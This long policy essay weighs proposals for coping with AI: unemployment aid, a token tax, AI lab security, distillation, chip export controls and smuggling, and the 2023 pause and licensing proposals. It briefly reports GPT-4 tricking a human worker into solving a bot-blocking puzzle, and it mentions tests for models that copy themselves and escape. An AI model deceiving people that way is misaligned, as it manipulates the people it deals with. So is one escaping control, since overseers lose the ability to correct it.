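A graduate who has never held a job normally can't claim unemployment insurance. Anthropic proposed monthly payments for such people once they could document a period of unsuccessful job searching, and for workers who had used up their benefits. People who took jobs in fields with shortages, such as child care or public safety, would get more. Anthropic meant these payments for unemployment of about 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's forecast. But if companies stop hiring graduates before they lay off anyone else,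 as VandeHei and Allen expected, graduates could need the money long before the national rate gets that high.

If help were limited to people displaced by AI, an agency would also have to decide whether each applicant lost the job because of AI, a recession or bad management, relying mainly on the employer's account. Unemployment insurance avoids most of this problem because laid-off workers qualify whatever the reason for the layoff. A special AI program could offer more generous help to fewer people, but it would spend some of its budget on disputes over why applicants lost their jobs.

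### What a token tax could raise

Amodei himself suggested sharing the gains through a "token tax", named after the short pieces of text that language models process and that companies often charge for. Whenever somebody used a model and the AI company earned revenue from it, perhaps 3 percent of that revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it "in some way". Amodei noted that this was against his economic interest. VandeHei and Allen wrote that if AI advanced as he expected, the tax could raise trillions of dollars.

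The yield is simply 3 percent of the companies' revenue:

| Yearly AI revenue | Yield at 3% | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue in July 2026 |
| $3.3 trillion | $100 billion | Yield would pay for 10 million trainees at $10,000 each |
| $33.3 trillion | $1 trillion | Revenue slightly larger than the whole US economy |

The Joint Economic Committee of Congress (2026) put US gross domestic product (GDP) at $33.01 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The true figure is probably slightly higher, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) later revised growth upward. AI revenue would therefore have to exceed the country's current GDP for the tax to raise even $1 trillion in a year. Raising "trillions" in a single year would take at least twice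 that much AI revenue.

AI revenue of $33 trillion is logically possible because revenue and GDP measure slightly different things. AI companies sell abroad, and when one company resells another's service, both sales count as revenue, while GDP counts only the value each company adds. But $33 trillion would be more than 300 times the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic in July.

VandeHei and Allen gave no period for the $1 trillion, so a more generous reading is that they meant the total over ten years. That would require average AI revenue of $3.3 trillion a year, about a tenth of today's GDP. They may instead have assumed Amodei's scenario of 10 percent annual growth. After ten years of that, the economy would be worth about $86 trillion, and the $33 trillion in AI revenue needed to raise $1 trillion a year would be nearly two-fifths of it. Neither level of revenue is likely by 2030,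 when Amodei's unemployment forecast ends. A 3 percent tax could finance a useful program, but it couldn't support a large share of the workforce in the years when he expected them to need it.

A higher rate would raise more money, but AI companies could pass the tax on to their customers by raising prices. Brookings describes token taxes on final users as consumption taxes, which it considers less harmful to investment than taxes on the computers themselves. Amodei's version would apply to business customers too. A law firm would pay more for AI and might pass the cost on to its clients. It would also have less incentive to replace a paralegal, but at 3 percent the effect would be small because AI often costs far less than a salary.

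*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 position paper, leaves open how much customers would end up paying. Under its enforcement proposals, a tax at the point of sale would apply where the customer uses the model, even if the company moved its data centers abroad. Auditors could start by checking reported token counts from outside the company, use standard rates where records were unreliable, and inspect the company's internal systems if necessary. A business that ran a free model on its own computers would be harder to tax under Amodei's plan, because no AI company would earn revenue from its use.

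The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Anthropic cited in October 2025, thought a token tax made sense while people still accounted for most consumption. If AI systems one day used a large share of the economy's resources for their own operations, a tax on people's use would miss much economic activity. The government might then have to tax chips and other hardware, even though that would discourage investment.

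Anthropic was more cautious about the tax than its chief executive, Amodei, had been. In October 2025, it said such taxes deserved serious study. The June 2026 framework lists levies on AI use only as one of several possible revenue sources if unemployment rises above its historical peaks, and Anthropic wrote that it was not ready to advocate specific policies for that situation. The same month, Amodei called for taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes to fund a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

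### Public funds and taxes in Congress

OpenAI published its own proposals in April 2026, which its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls "intentionally early and exploratory". Fortune (2026) reported that the company suggested taxes related to automated labor, incentives to keep and retrain workers, and a four-day week without a pay cut. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) adds that safety nets would expand automatically. Automatic expansion would at least address the problem of Congress acting late, provided lawmakers agree on the trigger beforehand.

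Its most ambitious idea was a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the money would come from. Gardels noted in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that Sam Altman had elsewhere proposed taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. A company worth $1 trillion would owe $25 billion of stock a year, over eight times what the token tax would raise from $100 billion of revenue. If the fund sold nothing, it would own more than a fifth of each company after ten years.

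Such a fund would grow fastest if AI companies became enormously valuable, which is also when many people might need the income. But shares can fall, and a government that owned a fifth of every frontier lab would have a financial reason not to regulate them strictly. The fund would also take time to build up. Anthropic conceded that its related proposal, investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age adults, would not cushion job losses in the near term. Someone who received $1,000 and earned 7 percent a year would have only about $2,000 after a decade.

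Members of Congress had also begun to propose ways to pay for help. In September 2025 Kelly announced an AI Horizon Fund to support union-led apprenticeships and coordinate state and federal training, though he had no immediate plans to introduce a bill. Technology companies would pay for the fund, perhaps through higher charges for power, water and land, or through taxes on AI-powered advertising or windfall revenue. In May 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar had his own AI tax proposal.

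Representative Ro Khanna preferred public jobs. His "Work for America" plan would hire a million people for public works and technology training. It would employ only one in ten of the workers who lose their jobs in Kelly's worst case.

Many senior Democrats didn't want to publish a bill on frontier AI before the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, quoted an aide asking in July why Democrats should negotiate with themselves before they knew who would be in that Congress. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, said the company was concentrating on the states because its ideas had a better chance there. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* concluded that AI companies can propose sweeping policies knowing they probably won't be adopted, and later claim to have warned Washington.

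### Leaving adaptation to companies

At an Axios summit in September 2025, Amodei said the government would probably have to provide for people during the transition. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, replied at the end of the event that this view "underestimates the resourcefulness of people". Axios' *Washington's next big debate* reports that he also objected to the assumption that government must have an answer to everything, and wanted to leave more of the adaptation to private industry.

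Helberg had a point that a company reorganizing its accounts department knows better than a federal agency which skills it will need next year. A government program might spend that year deciding what to teach, then train people for work that AI had just taken over. Ball and Cass accepted much of this argument, which is why they proposed paying employers to do the training.

An employer's interests may differ from those of the workers it no longer needs. A company that pays to retrain its staff may lose them to a competitor that didn't pay for the training. Anthropic raised a similar problem about automation, writing that any firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives to manage how fast companies displaced workers, as long as they applied to every company.

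VandeHei's own company, Axios, disclosed in the May column that its managers had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before they could get approval to fill it. In September VandeHei wrote in Axios that he and Allen had talked privately with 20 chief executives, all of whom were scaling back their hiring plans because of AI. Executives who agree to talk to these two columnists aren't a random sample, but the companies' training programs can't help people they don't hire.

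### The forecast in late 2026

Amodei's forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment in November 2026 was 4.0 percent, far below the 10 percent at the bottom of his range. That rate makes the job market look slightly better than it was. Payrolls fell by 6,000 that month, and Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell as people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. But even if all million people had stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would have been under 5 percent.

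Layoffs attributed to AI were also low. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such corporate layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Goldman count includes only layoffs that companies publicly attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

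Using a model meant to capture more of the effect, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. If that continued until May 2030, the total would be fewer than half a million jobs. Reaching 10 percent unemployment would take roughly 10 million more unemployed people, so the pace would have to increase about twentyfold.

AI was also creating some work. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction employment linked to data centers had grown by 319,000 jobs more than the general trend since 2022. Most of that work ends when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to get it.

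The evidence on young workers is closer to what Amodei predicted. Employers were hiring slowly but laying off few people, which resembles the first stage VandeHei and Allen described. Unemployment among young technology workers had risen above the rate for all technology workers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a large loss, but it covers only the most exposed occupations and is well short of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

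Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate economist at MIT who had long doubted the claims for AI's productivity, told Guggenheim in July 2026 that AI's recent progress had surprised him. He still thought Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs was unrealistic, but he definitely expected AI to be able to do 10 percent of jobs within ten years, and he said the disruption would be "huge". The political writer Richard Hanania was more skeptical. He said managers might keep employees whom AI could replace, for reasons that included having someone to boss around and someone to share the blame.

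Goldman Sachs expected AI's effect on jobs to stay small for about another year and then grow. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers over the whole transition. He found that automation does limited damage to employment in a healthy economy but much more in a downturn. The share of workers in routine jobs, such as clerical work, dropped during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover.

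Displacing 9 percent of workers over many years would not produce 9 percent unemployment if most of them found other jobs, but finding those jobs might take a while. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that those aged 35 and over were hit hardest. Goldman did not forecast a recession for 2027. If one came in 2028 or 2029, it would fall within Amodei's window, and states would have to handle the unemployment claims with whatever systems they had by then.

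## Security at AI companies and controls on chips

Lab security and chip controls are meant to affect who builds AGI first, whereas retraining and unemployment benefits would help Americans cope with it whoever built it. Both security and chip controls are meant to keep the most capable AI, and the equipment for making it, away from rivals until the United States has worked out how to manage such AI. Each is weaker without the other, because a rival that steals a finished model doesn't need the chips to train one, and a rival that can buy enough chips has less need to steal.

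In January 2025, Jake Sullivan complained that private companies were developing AI outside the government and its security clearances. He was partly concerned about dangerous technology spreading. Axios quoted him warning of "the democratization of extremely powerful and lethal weapons" if the United States got AI wrong.

In the Klein interview, Buchanan gave a more everyday example, the loose security around AI at San Francisco house parties. Even Marcus thought these comments were great. The risk at a party is leaked ideas rather than stolen models. A researcher can give away in two sentences what took colleagues months to test, and locking the office doesn't prevent that.

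### What the labs have to protect

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model. The owner may not notice, because the original files are still there.

Training methods are harder to secure than model weights because researchers remember them and can take them to their next job. Stolen methods may also be more valuable to a rival in the long run, since they help it build new models of its own, whereas stolen weights give it one model that will be out of date within months. Staff therefore need protection too, because a foreign government may try to recruit them or pressure their relatives.

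The RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, proposed five levels of security in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND defined each level by the strongest attacker it should usually stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
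| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

If AGI is as valuable as the columnists thought, a foreign government would have good reason to mount the largest kind of operation against an AI lab. RAND didn't think a lab could reach security level 5 without help from the national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not designed to stop state-backed programs that specifically targeted the company.

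The higher security levels also slow research. RAND recommended storing model weights on fewer systems and giving fewer people access to them, and researchers who have to request access run fewer experiments. A lab that adopted these limits alone would fall behind less careful competitors, which is an argument for the government to set one standard for all labs.

### What the government could supply

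In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye wrote that Silicon Valley lacked the counterespionage background needed for a race with China. He drew on a workshop where six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts doubted that the federal government could run AI development itself, as it had run the Manhattan Project. Laye thought the government could still be a security partner, supplying protection, guidelines and rules.

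The government could supply threat intelligence. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service is interested in a particular lab long before the lab notices, but it can share the details only if somebody at the lab has a clearance. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump told defense, homeland security and intelligence officials to work with AI developers against hackers and insider threats.

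Vetting is more difficult. A government background check can find debts or foreign contacts that an employer would miss. But many of the best AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, a large number of them in China, and the usual clearance rules would exclude many of them. Some would then take what they know to a competitor overseas. Although it wouldn't have addressed the house parties Buchanan mentions, a lab could lose fewer researchers by vetting only the few people who can reach the weights.

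Laye also wanted the government to coordinate compute and set goals so that AI could soon do ten years' worth of AI research in one year. This is in tension with his plan's first purpose, because security is supposed to gain time, and reaching that point as fast as possible would leave less of it.

### Distillation

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a company asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. A lab with level 5 security could therefore still lose much of its lead through ordinary customer access to its models.

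On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended it in talks that July as a standard technique.

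Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation mattered. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's account suits a government that wants to show American technology is still ahead, and the developers have the opposite motive. The distilling companies still needed their own chips, engineers and methods to turn another model's answers into a new model. But a company that starts from good answers needs less computing power to reach a given standard, so distillation weakens the chip controls even when no chips are exported.

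To limit distillation, a lab can look for accounts that behave like data collectors instead of ordinary users, and check who its large customers are. It can't prevent distillation completely while it sells answers to the public. The government could help by letting labs warn one another about customers they have blocked, since those customers can go to another lab. A lab can also keep its strongest model off the market and share it only with chosen partners, as Anthropic initially did with Mythos. That works only as long as the partners are trustworthy, which the White House doubted in the case of Mythos.

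### How chip controls work

The chip controls that Buchanan favored apply at several points between the designer of a chip and the person who uses it.

The Commerce Department first decides which chips the controls cover. It scores each chip by multiplying the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. The H200, made by the leading AI chip designer Nvidia, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400. A second test covers smaller chips that have a lot of computing power for their area, because a buyer could otherwise use more of them instead.

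Anyone who wants to send a chip above the threshold to a restricted country needs a license, which officials can grant, refuse or grant with conditions. The rules also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. Separate controls cover the machines for making advanced chips. Without these controls, China could respond to the chip rules by building its own factories with imported equipment.

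The seller has to find out who the customer is and who owns it. A seller that knowingly ships chips somewhere they shouldn't go can face fines, prosecution or the loss of its own access to American technology. Much of the daily enforcement therefore falls to companies that make money from the sales.

### From the diffusion rule to the remote-access rule

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022. A year later it extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. In January 2025, with days left in office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system and controlled the weights of certain advanced models. The closest US allies could have bought chips fairly freely, while most other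 countries would have faced limits.

A worldwide system makes sense if smugglers can route chips through almost any country. But the rule offended friendly governments that it placed in the middle tier. After industry and allies protested, Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one.

Meanwhile, Trump loosened the controls on China itself. His administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Sullivan criticized this in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a podcast interview recorded about a week after the AI Action Plan came out. He liked much of the plan but thought the decision to sell China the H20 did not match the plan's promise to deny it advanced computing. Later that year, after meeting Xi, Trump said approved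 Chinese customers could buy the far more powerful H200. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026.

By March the Commerce Department had also sent the White House a 129-page draft of new worldwide rules on chip exports. It was the sixth version, Axios reported, and a White House official said it did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls. The administration was trying to sell American chips to as many countries as possible while keeping them out of China, and Trump's advisers thought the draft put too much emphasis on the China goal.

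In *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, Quaggin (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China. This was partly because Beijing required its own import licenses. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company was thought to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

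Sales then grew quickly and stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter that ended on October 25, or perhaps 80,000 chips at about $30,000 each. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ya Libnan.

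The day before, the government had released the replacement for the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has three main parts:

- Exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any overseas data center that rents large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.
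- Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, because of the risk that somebody will send them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the shipments.
- Chip factories have to be more careful about whom they make advanced chips for.

The first part addresses a gap that had existed since 2022. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. Under the new rule, "large" means a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, in one data center or several linked ones. A developer could still rent less than that at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training, but well enough for running one.

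The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. These systems' chips can also train a language model, so enforcement will depend on somebody checking what the chips are used for. The rule had hardly begun to take effect by December because data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

It also deleted the diffusion rule's standing control on frontier model weights, which nobody had ever enforced. The deletion came during an argument about Chinese access to American AI. The Commerce Department could still act case by case, as it had against Anthropic in June.

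The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes such rules, but it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that this one had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau's own earlier draft had displeased the White House.

### Smuggling

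On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

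Most of the questions concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts its history, drawing partly on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington barred AI chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips, which sellers could ship without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

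Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang said he couldn't be responsible for whom his customers sold to. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice Department was investigating.

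McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the hearings revealed at least a massive compliance failure. Even if Nvidia broke no law, an official would have had reason to question a new company that had almost no money and billions of dollars of orders. A salesperson had an incentive to avoid those questions. To make the controls work, the government would have needed inspectors in Southeast Asia, and the lack of them is the same shortage of state capacity that Klein and Pahlka saw elsewhere.

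Huang could not or would not say how many chips had been diverted. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips, more than ten times the number Nvidia legally sold to China in the quarter to October.

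The firm published some of its evidence in *No Red Flags* by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026). China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Taiwan lists the country a server ships to, while China lists the country that made it, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Such detours are legal for ordinary servers, but the average server arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server costs and about the price of one full of AI chips.

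Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, which would need about a third of a gigawatt if each held eight chips. The public statistics therefore support roughly a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest may have arrived in other years or by other routes, but the evidence for it is private data that outsiders can't check. Even the smaller figure would mean that smugglers brought in more chips in 2026 than Nvidia sold under license that autumn.

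Senators from both parties were angry. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complaining of smuggling and remote access. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, also wanted to know why the government had let Nvidia sell so much to China. McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year, including one that would keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months, whatever the president preferred, and another that would tighten the controls on chip-making machines.

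The November rule left a gap inside the United States, because the controls cover exports and a sale to a Chinese company's American branch isn't an export. McGuire suspects that Megaspeed got some of its chips from the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

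### Data centers and power at home

Buchanan and Sullivan also favored building data centers in the United States. Sullivan supported selling American chips to friendly countries that met high security standards, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia if they did so. Trump had announced large deals with both in May 2025. But Sullivan wanted to limit the number of chips sold, so that the United States would not depend on the Middle East for compute as it had for decades for oil. He wanted most of the new data centers, and all of the most advanced training, to be in the United States.

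His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, added that if an AI system ever began improving itself rapidly, a five-gigawatt data center in Saudi Arabia would be a bad place for it to happen, because the American government would have no authority there. Data centers in the US would also be easier to inspect under the kind of US-China agreement Marsh wanted to prepare for.

Electricity was the main obstacle. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts by 2027, about a tenth of average US power consumption. A company can build a data center in a year or two, but a transmission line may take a decade to get through permits and lawsuits. The faster permitting Klein wanted would help.

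Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department in January 2025 to lease federal land for AI data centers. Trump replaced that order in July with one that sped up permits for large projects, including those that needed more than 100 megawatts of new power. The two administrations agreed on building data centers more than on anything else in AI policy, and private companies were eager to pay for them. The opposition came from people who lived near the sites or paid the electricity bills.

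Building more data centers in the United States increases the American lead without taking anything from China, so it avoids the diplomatic strain of export controls. But it doesn't protect the lead, because Chinese companies train their own models on answers produced in those data centers, and the operators may rent chips to Chinese customers. The data centers would also have been an expensive mistake if large language models had stalled, as Marcus expected, but by late 2026 a stall looked much less likely than when he wrote.

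### Did the controls slow China or help its chip industry?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones the public could use. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the models whose weights anyone can download, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the researcher Sebastian Raschka. American labs also had stronger unreleased models, so the real gap was probably wider.

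A lead of a few months can matter when AI progress is this fast. METR reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. But such a lead gives American companies only six months, and neither chip controls nor lab security requires them to use that time for safety.

We can't tell from the gap alone what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. The prices Chinese buyers paid are more direct evidence. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reported that supply was running short through both of China's main routes to Nvidia's computing power. Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners abroad to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese, and the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips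 had surged to $2.8 million. Those sales show that some chips get past the controls. But buyers wouldn't pay such prices if they could easily get the chips another way, and the money they pay smugglers can't be spent on more computing power.

Sullivan argued that advanced chips help a country build better weapons and intelligence tools, that China's technology companies have close ties to its military, and that no seller can ensure the army never uses chips sold for hospitals. He compared chips with jet engines, which the United States saw no reason to hand over to China, even though China eventually learned to make them.

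Labenz replied that supporters of the controls kept changing their goal. First they wanted to keep chips out of advanced weapons, then to stop China from training frontier models, and by 2025 some only hoped that the United States could run ten times as many AI workers as China. He said an ordinary Chinese person might see that as an attempt to deny them an AI doctor. Sullivan denied that this was the aim or would be the effect. But he had no good answer on the ten-to-one advantage, and if the controls limit how much AI China can run, they must also limit some civilian uses.

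Labenz also compared the chip controls with the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor. Sullivan saw no evidence that Beijing had decided it must fight over chips. He said that people who make this comparison often also say the controls don't work, and that it's hard for a policy to be both useless and intolerable. The two claims could both be true at different times, though, if the controls hurt China at first and then push it to replace what it can't buy.

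Some sign of that had appeared by August 2026, when James reported that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market just as the H200 became available. Nvidia and its allies had argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. When Washington allowed the sales, Beijing rationed them. It had plainly decided that relying on American chips was dangerous, and years of controls had given it good reason to think so.

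Still, the controls explain only part of China's effort. Beijing set up a large national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before Washington restricted AI chips, and would probably have wanted its own industry anyway. Chinese chipmakers also benefit from the controls mainly if they can get the chipmaking machines they need to expand production, so restricting both machines and chips helps them less than restricting chips alone. McGuire reported that China could still buy some advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML. One of the bills before Congress would stop those sales.

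The effect of the controls therefore depends largely on when AGI arrives. Labenz expected them to limit China in the short term, but if there was no AGI by 2030, he wouldn't bet against China, which had built a hospital in eight days. If the race ended in March 2028, the latest date that fits Klein's forecast, a Chinese chip industry that caught up in 2031 would be too late to affect it. If Marcus's longer timetable was right, the controls might leave the United States facing a competitor that no longer needed the products they restricted.

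## How these remedies differ from the earlier calls for a pause and for licences

With export controls, Washington tried to slow down Chinese AI companies. The best-known proposals of 2023 would have slowed down American ones, either by pausing their training of stronger models or by requiring them to get a licence first. None of the 2025 readiness columns proposed a pause or licences, although the writers thought AGI might be only a few years away.

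### The six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated eight days later, called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to include every key company, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. If the labs didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on March 29 that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. By early May the total was over 27,000.

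The signatories wanted the labs to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with independent experts, who would then audit them. The rules had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In 2023 nobody knew how to show that a large language model met that standard. The letter also didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause. A lab could have kept training in a data center that it claimed was only serving customers. Two years later, Marsh wanted engineers to solve this problem.

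The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called for stopping only the largest new training runs. Companies could keep selling their existing models and continue other research. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested limiting the total computation in a training run, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power. But OpenAI hadn't published that figure for GPT-4, so other labs couldn't have known exactly where the limit was.

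The institute thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It admitted that was also too short to finish the rules, but hoped the pause would create the political will to continue. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA worked out how to resume them safely. Those biologists had much less to lose by waiting, because they had no billion-dollar product to sell.

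People could support the pause without expecting AGI soon. Marcus and Acemoglu both signed the letter. The institute asked readers who thought AGI was hype to consider what existing systems could already do. GPT-4, for example, had tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

No lab paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Besides the pause, the letter's signatories wanted dedicated AI regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, audits, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Much of what the columnists proposed in 2025 fits under the last of these. The signatories wanted the labs to stop so that governments would have time for such work, whereas the columnists wanted governments to do it while the labs carried on.

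### Licenses for powerful models

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman made three proposals when Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms:

- A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could take the license away.
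- A model would have to pass safety tests before release. One would check whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
- Independent experts would check the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

The main difficulty was deciding which projects needed a license. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easiest, though the agency would have to keep adjusting it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would fall below either threshold.

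Before training a model, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do until afterwards. A licence based on capability can therefore control a model's release much better than its training. This matters if the danger is that a model escapes or is stolen, because either could happen before release.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching AGI, not for what models could do in 2023. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was milder than his answers in the hearing. In it he wrote that the government "should consider" a combination of licensing or registration. Registration only requires a company to tell the government what it is building, while licensing requires it to wait for permission. He also wrote that OpenAI was funding research on modernizing unemployment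 insurance and helping workers displaced by AI, two years before such ideas appeared in the columns.

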